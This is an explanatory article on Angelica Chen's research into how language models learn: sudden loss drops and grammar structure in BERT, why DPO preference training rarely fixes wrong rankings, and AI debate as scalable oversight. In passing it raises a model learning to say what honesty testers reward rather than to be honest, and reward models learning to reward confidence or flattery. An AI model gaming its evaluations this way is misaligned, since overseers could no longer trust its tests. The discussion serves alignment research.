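# Angelica Chen's research on how language models learn, and what it implies for AI alignment

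## Who Angelica Chen is and what the research needs you to know

Angelica Chen is a machine-learning researcher who studies how language models learn and how people can correct them. A language model is a program that predicts text; ChatGPT and Claude both run on very large ones. Many of Chen's papers on the subject come from doctoral work at New York University (NYU). They address fairly technical questions, such as when during training an ability appears, or whether a written comment teaches a model more than a score does. These questions bear on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what their developers intend, because a developer who wants an honest model needs a way to find out whether training has produced one.

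### Career and papers

Chen earned a computer science degree at Princeton, with a thesis on predicting depression and suicidality from social media posts, and then worked as a software engineer at Google in New York. Chen worked there on semantic parsing, which turns an ordinary sentence into a formal expression that a computer can run, according to an older entry in the NYU Center for Data Science's *People* listing. Chen then did a doctorate at NYU under Kyunghyun Cho, a professor of computer science, data science and health statistics who also co-founded Prescient Design, a company Genentech later bought. The older NYU entry lists Sam Bowman as a second adviser.

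Chen returned to Google twice as a student researcher, in 2021 to work on detecting stumbles and self-corrections in live speech, and in 2022–23 to work on language models that design neural networks. Chen's personal homepage lists the main interests as learning from "rich feedback" and understanding how language models learn, with biology as a later addition. Rich feedback, such as a written comment, can explain what to fix in an answer, whereas a thumbs-down only marks it as bad. The homepage still describes Chen as a current student, but the NYU Center for Data Science's current *PhD Students* list no longer includes Chen.

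The main papers follow in order of first appearance, with Chen's place among the authors as the computer-science bibliography dblp's *Angelica Chen* records it.

- Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote by hand a test for social bias in question answering. Second author.
- Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tried out one round of argument as an aid to human judges. Co-author.
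- Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, trained models on written comments. Co-author.
- Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, brought preference scores into the earliest stage of training. Co-author.
- Chen, Dohan and So (2023), in *EvoPrompting*, used language models to design neural networks in code. First author.
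- Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, applied written comments to computer programs. First author.
- Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, applied them to summaries. Co-author.
- Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, checked whether a model's answers agree with one another. First author.
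- Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, described training as passage through hidden states. Second author.
- Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, followed a model as it acquired grammar. First author.
- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, worked out how AI agents might learn to debate well. Second author.
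- Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, asked whether preference training makes models rank answers as people do. First author.
- Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, published the journal article on written comments. First author, jointly with Jérémy Scheurer.
- Chen, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Highly-Constrained Biophysical Sequence Optimizers*, turned language models to the design of biological sequences. First author.
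- Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, looked for preference training that keeps a model's answers varied. Second author.
- Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained models on hospital records. Second author.

Anyone who cites this work should give a first name and a title. "Chen et al., 2023" fits four preprints on the list with Angelica Chen as first author, as well as the debate paper, whose first author is Xinyi Chen of Google DeepMind and Princeton. Two different papers are titled *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. Several unrelated researchers in the field are also named Chen. Danqi Chen co-leads the natural-language group at Princeton and gave the lecture that Lobjanidze (2024) reported for Columbia University in *Training Language Models*. Annie S. Chen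 is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Yanda Chen, listed as a former student on He He's page *PhD students*, works at Anthropic.

### What Chen has said about AI risk

Chen does not seem to have discussed AI risk in any interview, essay or post. In *Misleading Endpoints*, a 2024 workshop talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen warned against judging a model only by measurements from the end of its training. Chen used the same abstract for a talk at NYU that October, listed as *CILVR Seminar*, and it does not mention danger from AI. Chen's views on safety therefore have to come from papers, most of them joint work. A sentence in a joint paper shows what the group agreed to print, but is weaker evidence of what any one member thinks.

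FAR.AI, an AI-safety research institute, lists feedback papers Chen co-wrote under "Alignment" on a page titled *Angelica Chen*. Bowman and He He supervised an Alignment Research Group at NYU, but Chen's entry in the NYU Center for Data Science directory does not mention the group. It gives Chen's interests as language understanding, robustness and generalization.

The debate paper is the closest to a safety argument. Debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people could not easily do or check themselves. Two AI agents argue over a question, and a judge decides which gave the better answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the scheme, reasoned that if lies are easier to refute than to tell convincingly, honesty is the best strategy. Chen and colleagues study the narrower problem of how the agents could find their best strategies.

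A move in a debate is a whole passage of text, so Chen and colleagues count N = 2ⁿ possible moves for responses of length n, with n in the hundreds or thousands. They measure play by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by making the single best fixed move in every round. Earlier work proves that an efficient algorithm can suffer regret on the order of √N, which is astronomically large, even if it can always compute the exact best reply to its opponent's past moves. If the agent adds random noise to the rewards before it computes each reply, expected regret over T rounds falls to the order of √(T ln N), and ln N grows only in proportion to n. Chen and colleagues extend this method to also control internal regret, the gain a player missed by not swapping one particular move for another each time it came up. In trial debates, adding noise improved the outcome in some scenarios.

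The mathematics concerns whether agents can reach an equilibrium. Irving's claim that the equilibrium is honest is still an assumption, and the evidence from human judges is mixed. Chen co-wrote a study of single-turn debates that found no significant gain in accuracy. Julian Michael and colleagues later let debates run to any length and found that judges were significantly more accurate than those who consulted a single AI that argued for the right answer half the time.

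### How a language model comes to answer a question

A language model answers a question like "What is the capital of Australia?" by predicting text rather than looking the answer up. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After this question, it might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, "Canberra" 0.3, and all other tokens a combined 0.2. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.3 and a full stop after it has 0.9, the answer "Canberra." has a probability of 0.27.

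These probabilities come in the first place from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict missing or next words in a large body of text. Nobody tells the model that Canberra is the capital. Somewhere in the text the words "the capital of Australia is" stand before "Canberra", and the model has to guess what follows. The number that training tries to lower is the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the target. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

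loss = −ln p(actual next token | the text before it)

If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.20. Training then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to lower the loss. If the probability later reaches 0.6, the loss on this token is about 0.51. Developers watch the average loss over many tokens. Some models, called masked language models, are trained instead to fill in a gap using the words on both sides, as in "Canberra is the ____ of Australia". The grammar study used this kind of model.

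Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training goes on, and a researcher can put the same question to all of them. For example, "Canberra" might have a probability of 0.001 at an early checkpoint, 0.02 and 0.03 at the next two, and then 0.6. A researcher who tested only the finished model would see just the 0.6.

Chang, Tu and Bergen found such jumps in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, which followed five pretraining runs and measured the loss on a million tokens that the models had not seen in training. The models produced short repetitive phrases before they could write longer, coherent text. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, in surprisingly similar ways across runs. A model can evidently get worse at predicting some tokens for a while even as it learns others.

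After pretraining, the model is good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions. Given the question about Australia, it may well continue with "What is the capital of New Zealand?", because quizzes on the web list one question after another. Fine-tuning addresses this by training the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case questions followed by good answers. It can use the same kind of loss as pretraining.

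The hospital models of Jiang and colleagues show how much the later stage matters. The researchers pretrained a family of models, Lang1, on 80 billion tokens of clinical records from NYU's hospitals mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. They then tested models on five practical tasks, such as predicting which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The score was AUROC, which for readmission is roughly the chance that a model rates a random patient who was readmitted above a random one who was not, so guessing scores 50%. Before fine-tuning, both general and specialized models scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on every task except predicting deaths. After fine-tuning, a Lang1 model with a billion weights beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64 to 6.75%. Pretraining on the records had not been enough for the predictions, though the researchers conclude that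 it made fine-tuning more efficient.

The next stage is usually preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. In the running example, one answer might be "Canberra" and the other "Sydney, Australia's largest city", and people pick the first. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a separate program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, which is the language model as it was before preference optimization. The slides *understanding and overcoming pitfalls in lm alignment* label the reward model a "proxy". The label fits because the reward model learns from people's choices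 and has no independent access to the facts. If people tend to pick the more confident answer, it can learn to reward confidence.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. The training pushes the model to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does.

### What developers can see

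After training, a developer has a lower loss and a model that answers "Canberra". The model may have learned a usable fact about Australia, or it may have learned only that "Canberra" follows this particular string of words. The loss on this one question can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a different question, such as which city the Australian parliament sits in.

Averaging makes the inference harder. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that abrupt gains happen throughout training but are hidden because the loss averages everything into a single number. Its method, POLCA, splits up the changes in loss and groups examples whose loss changes in the same way. On arithmetic and language tasks, the groups matched recognizable skills. Another 2026 paper, *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, reports that models made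 substantial internal progress while the loss curve looked flat.

On the Audible podcast episode *Training Is Nothing Like Learning with Naomi Saphra (Harvard)*, Saphra, a co-author of the grammar study, argues that many of the structures researchers find inside trained models are leftovers that were important early in training but are meaningless by the end. Chen makes a related point in the workshop abstract, that looking only at the endpoint "may misrepresent what the model actually learns during training".

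Chen does not apply the point to alignment there, but it holds for a model that gives honest answers just as it does for one that answers "Canberra". A model that passes every honesty test may have learned either to be honest or to say what testers reward. A developer who has only the loss and the answers must decide which before using the model where nobody is checking.

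## Sudden changes inside a model during training

A developer who has saved checkpoints during training can use them to trace how a model came to behave as it does. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues did this for grammar in BERT, a masked language model from Google. Earlier researchers had found structure inside BERT that resembled a grammatical analysis of the sentence, but it was unclear whether BERT needed this structure to get grammar right or whether it was a by-product of training.

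### How the study scores grammar

BERT is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and contains many components called attention heads. For each word in a sentence, a head assigns every other word a weight, which sets how much information flows between the two words. In a trained BERT, one head may put most of its weight on links between adjectives and the nouns they modify, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "builds ugly nests". Another may put most of its weight on links between verbs and their objects, such as "builds" and "nests". Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure.

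They score it with a method adapted from Kevin Clark and colleagues. For each word, they find the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it in a given head, and treat that as the head's prediction of the word's grammatical parent (the parent of "ugly" is "nests"). For each type of link, they keep only the most accurate head. The structure score is the share of words whose parent these heads predict correctly, measured on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. A high score means that the links are present in the attention weights, but not necessarily that the model relies on them.

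The researchers test grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". They mask each word in turn and add up the log probabilities that the model gives to the missing words. The model is right if the acceptable sentence gets the higher total, so guessing scores about 0.5.

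To date a sudden change in any score f, they look for the sharpest upward bend in its curve:

break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximizes [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps, and the second is the gain over the last Δ steps. Here is an invented series with Δ = 5,000:

| Step | Score | Gain before | Gain after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | | | |
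| 15,000 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 14 | 2 | 30 | 28 |
| 25,000 | 44 | 30 | 6 | −24 |
| 30,000 | 50 | | | |

The break is at step 20,000, just before the jump. The formula picks a step on any curve, even a smooth one, so it can locate a jump but can't show that one happened. On a falling quantity such as the loss, the formula as written marks the end of the drop. Finding the start requires flipping the sign.

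### Structure first, ability second

Chen and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They ran the training three times, each with a different random seed, a number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In all three runs the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

The drop in loss contained two events. The structure score rose sharply at the start and then leveled off. The BLiMP score began to rise sharply only after that, while the loss was still falling. On some of the individual grammar tests, accuracy dipped when the structure appeared.

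One measure of the model's complexity was intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe its internal representations of text. This declined for most of training but rose between the two breaks. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as a short phase of memorization.

The researchers checked whether the jumps appeared only because training took bigger steps during that window, fitting ordinary progress into less time. The jumps remained when they replotted the curves against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the total distance the weights had traveled.

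### Suppressing and promoting the structure

The order of events does not prove that the structure causes the ability. To test that, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

For each linked pair, the added term uses the highest attention weight that any head gives in each direction. A positive λ penalizes this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards it and promotes the structure. The table gives averages over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on these tasks before testing it.

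| Model | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 | BLiMP, 100,000 | Loss, 300,000 | BLiMP, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training stopped the model from acquiring normal grammar. By 300,000 steps this model had nearly caught up on GLUE, scoring 0.73 against 0.74, but not on BLiMP. Promoting the structure left grammar about the same and made the model much worse at predicting text. In this case, a developer who rewarded a model for showing more of a structure that seemed desirable would have ended up with a worse model.

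The penalty may have affected more than attention between grammatically linked words. Such words often stand close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues accept that the grammatical ability could be caused by something closely associated with the structure, rather than the structure itself. Their best evidence for a connection is that the ability still appeared after the structure when they changed the structure's timing.

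To explain why suppressing something useful for 3,000 steps improved the model, Chen and colleagues appeal to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first, sometimes at the expense of better ones. With the structure suppressed, the loss had an earlier break at around 6,000 steps, as the model learned a different strategy. This strategy seems to have relied more on distant context: the model first got better at filling gaps in long passages, and its attention depended less on how near a word was. The researchers suggest that the grammatical structure normally keeps the model from learning this strategy.

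The effect depended on when the researchers lifted the penalty. If they lifted it well before 6,000 steps, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. If they lifted it long afterwards, the structure never showed its usual sudden rise, but the damage to the model was limited. Lifting it during the transition produced the worst models on every measure. Chen and colleagues conclude that a mistake during such a transition can do lasting harm. That would matter to anyone who changes the data or the objective partway through training, although the evidence comes from one kind of intervention on one model.

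### How far the result goes

The advantage of brief suppression was small and did not last. The researchers chose 3,000 steps of suppression because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, so the comparison at that point is biased in its favor. By 300,000 steps, the loss was the same as for ordinary BERT. Despite the equal loss, the two kinds of model differed in their predictions by more, on average, than two ordinary runs with different seeds did.

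Three seeds is a small sample, and BERT is a masked model far smaller than today's chatbots, which predict the next token. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between the structure score and either loss or BLiMP score across 25 finished BERT models that another group had trained with different seeds. This need not contradict the earlier results, because if a model needs only a certain amount of structure and all 25 had enough, differences above that amount would not predict either measure. But a researcher who had only finished models would have had little reason to think the structure mattered.

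### Whether the jumps are real

Some researchers think that sudden gains in ability come mostly from the way people score models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) about "emergent" abilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones seem to have. If a ten-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, a steady rise in the chance of getting each digit right, from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, looks like a sudden gain because the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.001 to 0.03 to 0.35. In an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Schaeffer suggested that the finding could end the worry about unpredictable abilities in larger models.

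Chen and colleagues studied one model over time rather than models of different sizes, but both their grammar scores used thresholds, so the objection could still apply. They replaced the structure score with the average attention weight on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with p/(p + q), where p and q are probabilities the model gives to the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Both new curves still jumped. The loss, which also has no threshold, had dropped steeply too. The scoring objection therefore does not account for the BERT result.

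Other groups have since found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the performance of checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Performance began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether it was measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or a continuous error score. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues defined a jump. By their criterion, four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not show emergence.

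Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made the most useful contribution to this dispute in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained many models that differed only in their random seeds. On an addition task, with 200 seeds for each model size, some models could handle longer numbers than they had trained on and others couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily get a failure followed by a success, which would look like a sudden jump. Each model's success or failure was real, but the size at which the jump appeared depended partly on luck.

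Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion weights, reset the last layers of each to random values, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others did not. The copies also fell into two groups on a continuous measure, their loss on the exam questions, but their overall training loss formed one smooth distribution. A developer could not have told from the usual training curve which kind of model they had.

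Another of their experiments resembles the problem of telling an honest model from one that only passes the tests. They trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" That example fits both the correct English rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, and a wrong rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules produce different questions from a sentence like "My unicorn that can fly does sleep", but the training data included no question examples that distinguished them. When larger models in one setting were tested on such sentences, most random seeds produced a model that followed the correct rule every time, and some produced a model that followed the wrong rule every time.

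### Stages and detours

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road: Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to find when chance causes training runs to diverge, without deciding beforehand what the stages of training were. One task was modular addition, in which the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. Small models often memorize the training examples first and get new examples right only much later, a pattern called grokking.

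The researchers trained 40 models with different seeds. At each checkpoint they computed 14 summary statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical statistics, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The fitted model describes training as a series of moves between these states.

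On modular addition, some runs went straight from state 1 to state 3, where they solved the task. Others went through states 5 and 2 on the way, and some of these slower runs took thousands of extra passes through the data. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and time spent in it is associated with slower convergence. The share of checkpoints a run spent in each state accounted for 97.7% of the variation in convergence time. Part of that fit is almost guaranteed, since a run that solves the task late must spend more of its time in the states before the solution. The shares are also known only after the run ends, and Hu and colleagues say explicitly that they are not forecasting.

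They also removed the detours by using smaller batches of data and adding layer normalization, a standard component that keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The models then converged about 30 times faster, and all the runs followed the same path. Conversely, removing two stabilizing features from an image classifier created a detour. Delays and dependence on luck can therefore come from the training setup rather than the task. Chen and colleagues concede that the jumps in BERT might also vanish with the right architecture and settings.

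### Forecasting behavior from the inside

Chen and colleagues do not discuss AI safety in the grammar paper, but if internal structure regularly comes before behavior, developers might be able to detect a dangerous ability or tendency before it appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, includes forecasting a model's behavior among the safety uses of studying how the model learns. A measurement counts as a forecast only if it is available before the behavior appears and its prediction holds for models that were not used to develop it.

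Developmental interpretability, which explains a model by following how its internal structure forms during training, has produced several tools that could help. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated how freely a model's weights could vary without raising the loss. The nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within ε of the current minimum form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient (unrelated to the λ in the grammar penalty). Halving ε halves the volume if λ is 1 and cuts it to an eighth if λ is 3. A lower λ means that the weights can vary more freely.

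Hoogland and colleagues tracked this coefficient in a language model with about 3 million weights and used its plateaus to divide training into five stages. In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, it learned common short phrases. Over the next two, it built induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what came next. The heads began working together before the researchers could measure any change in the model's outputs. Nothing notable seemed to happen in the fifth stage. A second, smaller model, trained on regression problems, got better at typical inputs in later stages but worse at unusually large ones. The researchers present both models as case studies and do not claim that other models develop the same way.

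A coefficient like this can show that something has changed, but not what. POLCA, the method from *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, gets closer to identifying the skill involved. When the researchers grouped three-digit addition examples by their ordinary loss curves, at most 51% of the examples in any group required carrying a digit. With POLCA, which also takes account of the direction in which the weights are moving, they found a group in which 97% did. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and the researchers have used it only on models of up to 40 million weights.

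*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Zixi Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of cause. The researchers studied next-token models with 14 to 410 million weights, using ten seeds for each size. Abilities such as repeating a sequence appeared abruptly, along with new attention patterns, and at different times in different runs. When the researchers copied the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from a later checkpoint into the one just before the jump, the earlier model could do most of what the later one could. This supports the view that attention was the bottleneck, in a kind of model that Angelica Chen and colleagues had not tested. The explanation is still after the fact, because the copied patterns come from the later checkpoint.

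Two other papers from 2026 do make predictions. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports that models with 410 million to 13 billion weights acquire skills in a fairly consistent order, even when their training data differ. The researchers predicted the learning curves of held-out tasks from the similarity of the models' internal representations of different tasks. The consistent order is compatible with the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found, since skills can appear in the same order but at different times.

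*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) comes closest to a real forecast. The researchers fixed a timing rule for induction heads before measuring any of the test models. For one test model with a different architecture and data, the rule predicted 1.241 and the measured value was 1.244. In all 15 combinations of model and task, the internal mechanism appeared before the behavior. How much warning this gives depends on the behavior. The ability to copy a sequence exactly took about 1.27 times as long to appear as the mechanism, but the ability to use earlier context in ordinary text appeared at almost the same time as the mechanism. A simpler version of the forecast used one attention score taken 0.36% of the way through training, when the models did not yet have the ability at all.

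The rule covers only induction, a skill whose mechanism researchers had already worked out. To forecast dishonesty in the same way, they would need an internal score for it, like the one Chen and colleagues had for grammar. They would also need an experiment like the attention penalty to check that dishonesty depends on what the score measures.

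## What preference training changes and what it leaves alone

Developers usually try to make a model helpful or honest after pretraining, through preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that this mostly does not teach the model to give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the pairs that a model ranked wrongly before training were still ranked wrongly afterwards, even though the loss had fallen.

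### The DPO loss

Chen and colleagues measure ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They concentrate on DPO, which trains directly on the pairs. For one prompt, let p(w) and p(l) be the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and let r(w) and r(l) be the reference model's probabilities for the same two answers. The loss is

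loss = −log σ( β log[p(w)/r(w)] − β log[p(l)/r(l)] )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive number β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. Because the loss compares each answer's probability with its starting value, it can fall a long way while p(w) is still smaller than p(l).

### How open models scored

The researchers tested four open chat models with about 7 billion weights each: Zephyr, Tülu 2, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The response pairs came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which several people rated each pair. The models ranked only 40–42% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than chance.

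Answer length explains part of this. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, and people often prefer the longer answer. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about 0.001, while a hundred-token answer at 0.9 per token has one of about 0.00003, even though each of its tokens is more likely. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length by averaging over tokens, the scores rose to 53–54%.

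Even perfect training might not reach 100%, because it also has to keep the model near the reference model. Chen and colleagues therefore worked out what a perfectly trained model would do. If a share α of people prefer answer w, the best possible model p* under either DPO or RLHF satisfies

p*(w)/p*(l) = [r(w)/r(l)] × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

This assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden score and the difference between two scores determines the odds that a person prefers one to the other. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model favors the rejected answer by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If 80% of raters choose the preferred answer, the second factor is 4^10, or about a million, and the perfect model favors the preferred answer by about 48 to 1. If only 70% do, the perfect model still favors the rejected answer by nearly 5 to 1.

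Chen and colleagues did not know β for every model, so they computed the ideal score for five values from 0.01 to 10. The median ideal score was 93–99% without the length adjustment. With it, the median was 97–98% for three of the models and 73% for Gemma. The models' actual scores were 19 to 59 percentage points below these medians. The ideal scores are estimates, since a handful of votes gives only a rough idea of α.

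Preference training also changed the rankings very little. On Anthropic's dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness, Tülu 2's length-adjusted score was 51.8% before DPO and 51.4% after. But these models may have trained on different pairs from those in the test, so the researchers also ran the training themselves.

### Why wrong rankings rarely flip

They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the Anthropic data, using three random seeds for each, and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly had flipped to the correct order by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. Developers normally stop around there because further training starts to overfit. Until then, DPO had mostly widened the gap on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Many more pairs flipped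 only long after that point.

The formula for the loss explains how this can happen. Let c = log[r(l)/r(w)], the reference model's log-ratio in favor of the rejected answer, and let g = log[p(w)/p(l)], the trained model's log-ratio in favor of the preferred one. Rearranging the loss gives

loss = −log σ( β(g + c) )

The ranking is correct when g is at least 0. The loss gets smaller as g gets larger, so the ranking is correct exactly when

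loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

Here is the case from before, with β = 0.1 and c = 10:

| Log-ratio still favoring the rejected answer | Loss | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (start of training) | 0.693 | Wrong |
| 5 | 0.474 | Wrong |
| 2 | 0.371 | Wrong |
| 0 | 0.313 | Correct |

By the third row, training has cut the rejected answer's advantage from a factor of 22,000 to about 7, and the loss has fallen most of the way it needs to, but the pair still counts as wrong. If c were 100, the loss would have to fall below 0.00005 for the pair to count as correct. A pair that the reference model already ranks correctly also starts at 0.693, so we can't tell from the loss alone which pairs are correct.

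The hardest pairs in the Anthropic data have much larger values of c. In one conversation, a user says they will check a VPN provider's reviews on Trustpilot. The preferred reply is a long paragraph on comparing VPNs, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-ratio is 457.6, which makes the short reply about 10^199 times as probable as the long one. After training, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over three runs, well above the starting value of 0.693, so training moved the pair in the wrong direction in at least one run. Nearly all of the original gap must come from length, and it is not obvious that a good model should close it.

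Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, responded to the finding by giving difficult pairs less weight. They multiply the DPO loss by p^γ, where p is the probability that the model in training implicitly assigns to the human preference, and γ is 0.05. A pair with p = 0.01 keeps about 79% of its loss. With Llama-3-Instruct 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, was 54.7%, compared with 48.2% for ordinary DPO. A version that gave difficult pairs more weight did worse than DPO. But Liu and colleagues define a wrong ranking differently from Chen and colleagues. In *FocalPO*, p depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model, so every pair starts at 0.5, however badly the reference model ranks it. The method gives less weight to pairs that training has pushed the wrong way, so its success does not directly test Chen and colleagues' explanation.

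### Why win rate and ranking accuracy part

Developers more often evaluate a chat model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to a comparison model's. Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints of Pythia with the reference model, using GPT-4 to judge answers to 500 prompts. At first, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the drop in win rate.

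In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a number between 0 and 2. When the multiplier was 1.25 or more, which strengthens the reference model's influence, the two measures moved together. The researchers speculate that pushing the stored answers too far apart damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

Two of the study's researchers later explained more precisely that ranking accuracy depends on answers already in the dataset, while win rate depends on what the model writes. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.3, "Sydney" 0.5 and everything else 0.2. Suppose training changes these to 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75. The model now ranks Canberra above Sydney, and with β = 0.1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.603, but the model gives the right answer only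 20% of the time, down from 30%.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, use this kind of case to show that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. They also prove that win rate, or a variant that rescales the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation that meets two conditions. First, when the model and its opponent each have only one possible answer, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer. Second, each answer must count in proportion to how often the model gives it. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because a pair counts in full even if the model would almost never write either answer.

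The proof takes the raters' preferences as given, so a model that wins by flattering them still gets a high score. Training for win rate also doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, RLHF optimized a form of win rate but fell well short of what the theory predicted. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of the optimization, and recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

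### Where the lost probability goes

In the Canberra example, both stored answers lost probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred answer becomes less probable even as the loss falls. This can be harmless if the probability moves to another good answer. But when they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most.

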